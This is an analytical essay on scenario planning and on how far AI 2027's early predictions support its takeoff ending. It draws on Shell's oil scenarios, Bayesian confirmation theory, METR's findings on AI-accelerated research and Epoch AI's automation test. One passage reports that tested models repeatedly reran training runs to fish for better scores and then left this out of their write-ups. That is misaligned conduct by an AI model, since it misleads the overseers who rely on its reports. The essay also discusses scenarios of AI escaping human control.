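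Planners judge a set of scenarios by what people do with it. In a film by Shell, the strategy scholar Philip Bobbitt says scenario planning is really about how people make decisions now, though it is tempting to think it is about the future. Kees van der Heijden wrote in *Scenarios strategy and strategy process* that a scenario thinker recognises when trying harder to predict what will happen brings little, and asks "What do we do if...?" instead. Managers can then look for plans that would work in several futures. They may also recognise sooner which future is arriving, because they have already imagined its early signs.

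Watching for early signs of a scenario is somewhat like scoring its predictions. An event is a useful sign only if it is more likely under one scenario than under the others, so even planners who write down no probabilities have to compare roughly how likely the event is under each.

### What Shell expected before the 1973 oil shock

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to Shell's experience of the 1973 oil crisis. In October of that year, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil quadrupled. In a history of its scenarios, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

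Wack's team had asked how much oil each producing country would want to sell. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend all the money it would earn by meeting consumers' demand. Indonesia could have spent the income but lacked the reserves. No country had both ample reserves and a strong need for the money, so the team expected producers to hold back oil and raise the price.

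In September 1972 Shell's scenario team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies fell short in 1975, when the companies and the producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement. In the B family there was enough energy, and the team wrote it to show managers how much luck their optimism required. One B scenario needed what Wack called three miracles, the first of which was in exploration. Every oil province had to yield enough new oil at the same time, and Shell's staff gave each a 30% chance. With three provinces and independent results, the chance of all succeeding would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.

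By 1973 the team had discarded the B family of scenarios, partly because one of them required ten years of slow growth and the world economy was booming. The team now considered the disruption certain, though not its date, size or consequences. Shell's planners had therefore used probabilities, rejected a scenario because of early events, and made a prediction, all of which their successors discourage.

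The embargo came two years before the date in the scenarios. How good the prediction was in other respects depends on which of Shell's documents one reads. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, went back through them. He had become Shell's chief economist in January 1974. His account and Wack's together give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
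| January 1971 | A probabilistic forecast has oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975 |
| September 1972 | Wack's team presents a disruption around 1975 as the most likely outcome |
| January 1973 | The highest oil price in a new set of scenarios is $6.15 |
| May 1973 | A report warns of a threat to industrialised countries, on what its writers admit is "an extreme assumption" |
| October 1973 | The embargo begins |
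| October 1974 | A scenario book introduces the name "the Rapids" for the turbulent period |

Before he joined Shell, Jefferson had given its chairman a guess of $10 to $12 a barrel, which he thought proved right. By that measure, the price in Shell's most alarming scenario was not much more than half the actual price. The 1971 forecast was far less accurate, which supports the planners' complaint that a document full of probabilities can mislead readers more than a story can.

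Wack presented "the Rapids" as the scenarios of 1973, although by Jefferson's account the name came a year after the embargo. But the idea could be older than the name. Turnbull's *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022), which draws on Wack's papers and British government archives, also dates the warning of a major break in the oil market to September 1972.

Shell's managers made less use of the warning than the company's version suggests. The 1971 scenarios prompted no action. Wack estimated that after the 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really preparing for a disruption. Only the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. Shell then gave its national companies more freedom to respond on their own. In 1981, while competitors were stockpiling oil, Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed.

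But the early scenarios also led Shell into a bad investment. They included a future with much more coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business. Jefferson called the purchase costly, and Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be profitable. Acting on the scenario cost Shell money, although a planner could reply that it only described a possibility.

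Historians disagree about how much the scenarios mattered. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook questioned whether they affected Shell's strategy and thought Wack's reputation owed a lot to later self-promotion. Turnbull welcomed this correction but found evidence in Wack's papers that his forecasts did influence the company. Scenarios can also be used to persuade people, whether or not they are accurate. Shell used Wack's to warn the British government and to discourage it from interfering in the oil business. Andersson describes the scenarios as tools of influence, meant to convince managers, governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role.

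Companies other than Shell also expected trouble and warned governments about shortages. Madureira, a historian who examined whether people could have foreseen the shock, credits the American diplomat James Akins as well as Wack and Newland. Shell's planners seem to have understood the oil market better than most, but it is unclear how much the company gained from this.

Shell's scenarios are also a problem for the view that scenarios should not be scored. People admire them because they were right about something as important as the 1973 oil shock, but on this view they deserve no credit for it. Critics also count Shell's misses. E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* quotes one who thought Shell's planners had overlooked the fall in demand that came with the COVID-19 pandemic.

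### Whether scenario planning improves decisions

One famous case can't show that a method works, and better evidence is scarce. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, few of which have been tested. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a review of the research, describes the field as "Populist Science", meaning that it has high practical relevance but little rigour. Schoemaker himself has called the evidence "anecdotal".

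A typical anecdote concerns UPS, an American delivery company that bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market with convincing UPS's managers to make the purchase, but they might have made it anyway. At an anniversary gathering described in strategy+business, some practitioners themselves worried that people enjoyed a few days of expanded thinking and then went back to business as usual.

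In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement and found three, all with students. Two gave opposite results. Schoemaker's MBA students put wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology undergraduates became more confident than a control group. In the third, by Meissner and Wulf, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded, and the students rated their own decisions more highly.

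In a field study by Phelps and two co-authors, companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But this may be because successful companies have more time and money for planning.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran three workshops with working experts on real decisions about American freight transport, such as investments in highways, railways and ports. Before each workshop, the experts gave their recommendations for the next 30 years. They spent the morning with a single scenario and saw the whole set in the afternoon. The first two workshops tested the experts' confidence, and the third tested their preference for flexible strategies.

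| Measure | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, workshop at an ocean port | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Choices of the least flexible strategy, federal agency | 65% | 50% |
| Choices of the two most flexible strategies, federal agency | 20% | 34% |

Average confidence hardly changed at the port, although about 70% of the individual judgements did. The shift towards flexible strategies is what planners hope for, since people who can't predict the future have reason to keep their options open. However, the workshops had no control group, and the experts may have taken a day of comparing futures as a hint that flexibility was the right answer.

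The morning sessions are more relevant to *AI 2027*, because each expert had then worked with only one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation. At the port, when experts changed their judgement of an investment that suited their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. Their advice moved towards what fitted their scenario, although they had learned nothing about how likely it was. Some of the shift may have come from a wish to be consistent, because the experts had just voted on which investments suited the scenario. Other experiments have found that scenarios can also make people think the events in them are more likely.

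*Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closer to measuring whether decisions improve. Its participants played a business simulation game designed so that they had to change strategy to succeed. Players who first imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one, though the effect depended on how well they had done before. But in a real market a company sometimes does best by keeping its strategy, and an exercise that encourages change could then do harm.

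These experiments show that scenarios can change what people recommend, but none followed real decisions to test whether the new recommendations were better.

### Whether AI 2027 is this kind of scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the introduction to *AI 2027* that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They added that concrete predictions would make it possible to judge years later who had been right, and they have since graded their own predictions twice. If they count the hits as evidence of foresight, they can't fairly dismiss the misses as illustrations.

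*AI 2027* also lacks the contrasting futures that a scenario planner would include. Its two endings separate only when the committee votes on Agent-4 in the autumn of 2027, by which time AI already does AI research better than people. A planner at Shell would probably have added a surprise-free scenario in which AI improves steadily but remains an ordinary tool, and perhaps another in which progress stalls. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead left the alternatives to other people and planned to award prizes for the best ones.

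The argument that a scenario is a planning tool rather than a prediction suits the later chapters of AI 2027 better than the earlier ones. AI 2027 calls predicting superhuman AI an "impossible task", like predicting how a third world war would go, but considers it worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. People don't judge a war game by whether the war happens. A government could use the "race" ending in the same way, by asking whether it would learn of a misaligned model in time and who could order a company to stop using it. For that purpose, the ending only has to be likely enough to be worth preparing for, and a correct revenue forecast for 2026 is little evidence that it is.

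In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that *AI 2027* failed both as a forecast and as an analysis of possible futures. He objected that it describes one vivid future without seriously considering others or estimating how likely each step is. He also thought the storytelling hid gaps in the argument. For example, readers learn about Agent-3 from a briefing for the president rather than from an explanation of how anyone could build it. To illustrate how improbable he thought the whole story was, Marcus supposed that it required eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is then about 4 in 100 billion.

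That result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure and the assumption that the steps are independent. Success at one step can make the next much more likely. If each of the eight steps has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all eight is 0.4%, and if each has an 80% chance, it is 17%. A takeover could also happen by a different route.

Marcus's complaint about missing probabilities is stronger than his arithmetic. The research supplements contain probability distributions for AI capabilities, and he called the one on superhuman coding thoughtful. But the story depends just as much on political choices and the AI's goals, and readers get no comparable numbers for those.

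Marcus also made predictions of his own, with mixed results. He thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and he was largely right, since AI's contribution that year fell far short of what the scenario described. He also thought systems like Agent-1 would most likely remain demonstrations "for years" while developers debugged them, which METR's later findings at Anthropic contradict.

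Kokotajlo told Collier that stories complement probabilistic forecasts, and he doesn't claim they can replace them. In his experience, a possibility can become less plausible when the writer spells out every step and can't fix the plot holes, or more plausible when each step turns out to make sense. People who argue in abstractions such as "fast takeoff" can also compare stories to find out what they disagree about.

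In 2021, while writing the part of his scenario about chatbots' views of themselves, he had to ask what they would say about their place in the world and what they wanted, and how that account would develop between chatbots and people. He told Collier that nobody had asked this at the time, and that he thought of it only because he was writing the scenario.

These are good reasons to write scenarios, but they apply equally to stories that turn out to be wrong, and they don't answer Marcus's objection about probabilities. Early events are also harder to interpret when there is only one story. Shell's planners could reject their slow-growth scenario in 1973 because they had written others in which a boom made sense. To test *AI 2027* in the same way, a reader has to find out what people with a different view of AI expected in 2025 and 2026.

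## Do the early steps tell rival views apart?

A scenario's correct early predictions support its ending only if people who reject the ending expected something different. Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction.

### Claims that share in evidence for something else

In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel examined a simple theory of evidence, in which an observation confirms any hypothesis that logically implies it. Suppose a theory of planetary motion implies that Mars will appear at a certain point in the sky tonight. The same theory combined with the claim that Atlantis existed also implies this, so on this account of evidence, seeing Mars there confirms the combination. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, traces this difficulty to Hempel. Clark Glymour pressed the objection in *Theory and Evidence*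 (1980) and argued that a good account of evidence should show which parts of a theory an observation bears on.

Probability theory makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it, as Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, proved. Let H be a hypothesis, E some evidence and X an extra claim. They call X irrelevant if, once H is assumed, adding X makes no difference to how probable the evidence is:

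P(E given H and X) = P(E given H)

If E raises the probability of H, it then raises the probability of "H and X" by the same factor. The proof takes two lines. Bayes' rule gives the first, and the definition of irrelevance turns it into the second:

P(H and X given E) = P(H and X) × P(E given H and X) ÷ P(E)

P(H and X given E) = P(H and X) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

The factor P(E given H) ÷ P(E) is greater than 1 whenever E supports H, and it is also the factor by which H itself rises. Dividing the second line by the matching equation for H alone gives another result, which matters more for scenarios:

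P(X given H and E) = P(X given H)

Someone who already accepts H therefore learns nothing about X from the evidence.

For example, suppose a scenario predicts that AI progress will be fast in the mid-2020s and that AI will then escape human control. If fast progress has a 50% chance, and escape has a 10% chance given fast progress, the whole scenario has a 5% chance. If a run of accurate forecasts raises the chance of fast progress to 90%, the scenario's chance rises to 9%, but the chance of escape given fast progress is still 10%.

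Whether H or the story gains more depends on the measure. Both probabilities grow by a factor of 1.8, but H's rises by 40 percentage points and the story's by four. The likelihood ratio is also higher for H, at 9 compared with about 1.9 for the story. Hawthorne and Fitelson showed that, measured by the difference in probability or the likelihood ratio, evidence for H supports H more than it supports H with an irrelevant addition, unless H already guarantees the addition.

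Hawthorne and Fitelson's definition of irrelevance suits AI scenarios better than Fitelson's earlier one, which required X to be independent of H as well as of the evidence. A takeoff (X) depends on whether AI progress is fast (H), so it doesn't meet the earlier requirement. Hawthorne and Fitelson use the example of a coin. Whether the coin is fair affects the chance of heads on both the first toss and the second, but if you know it is fair, the first toss gives you no information about the second. Similarly, fast progress could make both a high benchmark score and a takeoff more likely, while the score gives no information about the takeoff to someone who already expects fast progress.

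Failed predictions produce a similar oddity, which Crupi and Tentori considered more troublesome. If a failed prediction cuts the probability of H from 50% to 25%, the probability of the story, which only adds an unrelated claim to H, falls from 5% to 2.5%. H loses 25 percentage points and the story loses 2.5. A long story can therefore seem little damaged by a failed prediction because it had so little probability to lose.

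The same causes may drive the whole sequence in *AI 2027*, so its defenders can reply that the later steps are not irrelevant additions. This reply works only if the shared causes make the early steps more probable in a world heading for a takeoff than in one where progress is fast but no takeoff follows. If 2025 and 2026 would have been the same in both worlds, the later steps are irrelevant in Hawthorne and Fitelson's sense, even if they have the same causes as the early ones.

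### Three views and one early record

Most arguments about *AI 2027* compare its view with the view that AI is overhyped. On a third view, between these two, AI improves quickly for years but never speeds up its own development enough to cause a takeoff. The table gives each view an initial credence and an invented probability for each of three early steps: growth in computing power, benchmark scores and revenue. Multiplying a view's three probabilities gives the probability, on that view, that all three steps happen.

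| View | Credence before | Computing power | Benchmarks | Revenue | Whole record | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.336 | 0.20 |
| Fast progress without takeoff | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.315 | 0.75 |
| Slow progress | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

The last column is each initial credence multiplied by the probability of the record, then divided by the sum of the three products. The products are 0.0336, 0.126 and 0.0075, and their sum is 0.1671.

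The probability of the takeoff view has doubled, but that of its nearest rival has almost doubled too. The odds between them were 1 to 4 before the record and 1 to 3.75 after it, a likelihood ratio of only 1.07. Both views gained because slow progress lost nearly all of its 50%, which was split between them roughly in proportion to the probability each already had.

More evidence of the same kind would barely raise the credence in a takeoff. Even if it ruled out the slow view completely, the credence would only reach 0.21, and it would stay there until something happened that was more likely under one of the two remaining views than the other.

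How impressive the record looks also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Someone who had already ruled out slow progress, and gave 20% to a takeoff and 80% to fast progress without one, would raise the chance of a takeoff only to 21%. This may be why the same record worried Collier, who began as a moderate, but did not move the LessWrong reader who shared the scenario's technical expectations up to the start of 2027. The likelihood ratio between takeoff and slow progress is about 22, so people who debate only those two views will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

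### The Limits to Growth and RCP8.5

Two older scenarios show how easily this happens with real data. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two co-authors, used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources up to 2100. In its "standard run", growth continues into the twenty-first century, followed by collapse.

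In a 2008 article, the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared the model with data for 1970 to 2000. The data matched the standard run well. They were a poor match for two other runs, one in which technology solves many of the problems and one in which governments deliberately stabilise the world. This was a fair test between the three runs, but the data ended before the collapse in the standard run begins, and none of the runs represented the main rival view, held by many economists, that growth would continue without a collapse. Those economists would also have expected population and industrial output to rise between 1970 and 2000.

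Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with newer data and four runs from a later edition. Two of them fitted best. In one, the world has twice the natural resources of the standard run, and pollution eventually causes a collapse. In the other, rapid technological progress prevents a collapse, although growth still ends. Their curves stay close together until around 2020, about when her data stopped. She concluded that growth would probably halt within a decade or so, but that fifty years of data could not yet show whether a collapse would follow, which was the question that had made the book famous.

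RCP8.5 is the highest of four pathways for greenhouse gas emissions that climate scientists adopted around 2010. Many studies treated it as what would happen without climate policy. In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended it by pointing out that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that this was the wrong quantity to compare. The pathway's very high later emissions come from burning fossil fuels, mainly coal, and actual fossil emissions were already below the pathway's. Higher emissions from land use had hidden the gap. The fifteen-year total also comes mostly from years when the four pathways barely differed. By 2100, annual emissions more than double in the highest pathway and fall below zero in the lowest.

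Hausfather and Peters's view has since prevailed. The scientists designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models, led by Detlef van Vuuren, judged that emissions as high as RCP8.5's had become implausible because of cheap renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends, and their new high scenario is lower. RCP8.5 had passed its early test almost perfectly, but looking closely at one component would have been more informative than looking at the total. A similar test for an AI takeoff scenario would examine the component on which it and its nearest rival disagree.

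### What other forecasters expected of 2025 and 2026

Forecasts from people with other views show which parts of *AI 2027*'s record were distinctive. Around the start of 2025, before the scenario came out, the AI Digest asked 421 people to make predictions for the year, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Half the respondents expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

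| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
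| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

*AI 2027* predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of the year, close to what this group expected by the end of the year. The scenario's benchmark predictions therefore mostly matched common opinion among people who followed AI closely, but with somewhat earlier dates.

Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who disagreed greatly about AI's dangers often made similar short-term forecasts.

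Epoch AI gave a reason benchmark scores distinguish the camps so poorly. Someone can expect advanced AI to take decades either because they expect scores to rise slowly or because they think high scores mean less than others suppose. It said Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differs from Lifland mainly in the second way. If both expect AI to pass the tests, seeing it pass can't settle their disagreement.

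Forecasters who expected slower progress were much less accurate. Todd checked his own forecasts and those of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he had joined in August 2025. He was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but his forecasts for mathematics and programming were still well below the actual results.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
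| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the panel: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most of the panel: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd found that only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Even *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was too low.

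These misses are strong evidence against slow progress, but they don't obviously favour a takeoff over its nearest rival. Both views implied rapid gains, and the gains were larger than forecast under either. Although a takeoff implies accelerating progress, the unexpectedly fast gains are just as easy to explain without one. Todd attributed his low early forecasts mainly to uncertainty over whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and it did.

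On 1 January 2025, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus predicted that companies would hype AI agents endlessly that year, but that the agents would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. Three months later, *AI 2027* described the agents of mid-2025 in almost the same way. Both were largely right, so their success on this point is no reason to trust one over the other on superintelligence.

Marcus did worse where he disagreed with the optimists. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee how far AI would soon get in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 are strong evidence against the belief that language models could not produce new mathematics. But proofs are unusually easy to check, unlike much of the work of improving AI.

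Good forecasters also disagree about self-improving AI. In September, Ramez Naam made a sceptic's case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He had predicted the fall in the cost of solar power and batteries long before most people noticed it. A reader who trusts forecasters because of their past successes has to explain why Kokotajlo's count for more here than Naam's.

### Where the views first disagree

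*AI 2027* first clearly differs from its nearest rival when it predicts that AI will speed up AI research. The rival view, which expects fast progress but no takeoff, accepts that AI can help researchers but expects that help to be limited by things like too few chips for experiments or work that AI does badly. Experts already disagreed about this before the evidence of 2026. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop on how far such automation could go, where participants disagreed because they held different assumptions.

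Until the autumn, much of the evidence was opinion. In May METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were not yet automating research to a dangerous degree. It found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answers were coarse, and earlier METR work had shown that people judge such things badly. METR's November study, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, therefore changed the argument more than another survey could have.

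Many specialists had not expected such a large speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and pointed out that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of event, which it calls dramatic acceleration. Progress has to be twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra read METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic itself wrote, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with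 Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might plausibly have passed an early warning threshold.

A rival explanation of the doubling does not involve help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it on LessWrong in November, using the public version of the index METR relied on. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's scores accounted for that acceleration. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

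OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic was simply getting the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. If reasoning models had instead doubled the industry's pace in 2024 and AI researchers had doubled it again in 2025, we might expect the industry to be moving four times as fast as before.

This explanation fits METR's finding that the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny reported that METR offered two other explanations for that figure: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also accepted that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace are in the redacted evidence,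 so readers can't tell whether they rule out nostalgebraist's account.

Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes it hard to maintain the simplest sceptical reading, that the company made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz wrote that one could argue for this reading from the public models alone. The unreleased models don't refute nostalgebraist, who proposed a lasting change of pace rather than a single jump.

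### How much the speed-up should count

Suppose a genuine doubling caused by AI had a probability of 0.3 by this date on the takeoff view, 0.1 on the view of fast progress without takeoff, and 0.01 on the slow view. A reader who started with the earlier example's credences of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.04 in these views, and was sure that AI had caused the doubling, would raise their credence in the takeoff view to 0.44. This observation would shift the reader's credences more than the whole earlier record did, because its probability differed between the two leading views.

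Suppose there is also a 10% chance that METR would have reported the same result if AI had not caused a doubling, for instance because reasoning training arrived late. The probability of METR's report becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 on the takeoff view and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 on its rival. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to less than 2, and the probability of the takeoff view ends at about 0.33. A modest chance of a false alarm removes almost half of the gain, which is why the redactions matter so much.

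A reader also has to decide which predictions the takeoff view makes that its rival does not. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated two conclusions that people often confuse: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He thought METR's findings strongly supported the first and moderately supported the second.

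Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, divided the process of self-improvement into three links and considered what METR's findings meant for each:

| Link | What it needs | Davidson's change of view |
|---|---|---|
| Better models do more research work | A large gain in useful labour from each improvement | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More research work means more total research effort | Labour that can make up for scarce computing power | Slightly stronger |
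| More effort produces better models | Good ideas that do not become too hard to find | A bit stronger |

The two views disagree mainly about the middle link. The pace of progress doubled although growth in training compute did not speed up, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips. The doubling is still consistent with a more moderate sceptical view, that scarce computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, because it is well below that cap. Davidson found the moderate position more plausible and thought the question "could still go either way".

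METR reported no sign of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, a point Lorica considered important. METR was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

### Whether AI can do the research alone

The *AI 2027* scenario depends on AI replacing researchers by August 2027, not just speeding them up. In October Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can do this, which Owen and Bye (2026) summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips, without internet access. Each model had to invent a method for the later stages of AI training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own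 earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A laboratory that relied on such researchers would have to check everything they did, which would use up some of the time they saved.

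Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye concluded that having ideas and carrying them out were both still obstacles. They tested only one invention, so a different one might have given another result. They also noted that recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

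*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post on two case studies, reports similar evidence. In each study, agents were given the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with METR's doubling. In late November, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reported that AI agents now write and run code, repair research systems, carry out experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. An agent can save the person running a project a great deal of time even if it can't run the project itself.

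The failures are also weaker evidence against a takeoff than they seem. At the end of 2026 in the scenario, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research that people still direct, so *AI 2027* did not predict success on Epoch AI's test either. Suppose success had a probability of 0.15 on the takeoff view and 0.03 on its rival. Success would then have had a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of a takeoff. Failure has a ratio of 0.85 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.88, which only slightly lowers the odds of a takeoff. The same failure at the end of 2027 would be much stronger evidence against a takeoff, because by then AI does all the research in the scenario.

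### When the views will separate

The takeoff view and its rivals now differ on whether Anthropic's pace will keep rising. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace has risen to a new level and will stay there until something else changes. If computing power caps the speed-up, the pace may rise for a while and then level off. If the gains compound, it will keep rising, and Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

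Even this takes time to show in the data. The following comparison measures progress in years at the old pace. It assumes that on one view the pace stays at twice the old one, and on the other it starts there and doubles each year, which is a gentler acceleration than Cotra's.

| Time from now | Steady pace | Compounding pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 8.7 |

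METR's estimate of the current pace has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, so a difference of 20% after six months would be too small to detect with similar data. The difference might be detectable after a year and would be obvious after two, but on the scenario's dates the takeoff would be over before two years had passed.

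## Does accuracy carry over to longer horizons and other subjects?

Readers who don't want to wait for events to distinguish the takeoff view from its rivals could trust the remaining predictions of people who have forecast well so far. This makes sense only if people who are more accurate about the next two or three years are also more accurate about the next ten or thirty. Skill at predicting benchmark scores would also have to carry over to subjects such as politics and war.

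### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct test comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They gave probabilities for events ranging from a few years away to the end of the century, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

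By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the participants did on them. Both groups had badly underestimated AI:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
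| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

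The experts were therefore closer on AI, and the superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which could explain why they did better on hydrogen but worse on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

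The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accuracy gave almost no guidance on whether to side with the participants who feared AI or those who didn't.

The two sides had also failed to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They thought this was consistent with people looking for evidence for their own side when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. But the two sides may simply have had similar expectations for the next few years, as the takeoff view and its nearest rival do.

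### How to read a correlation near zero

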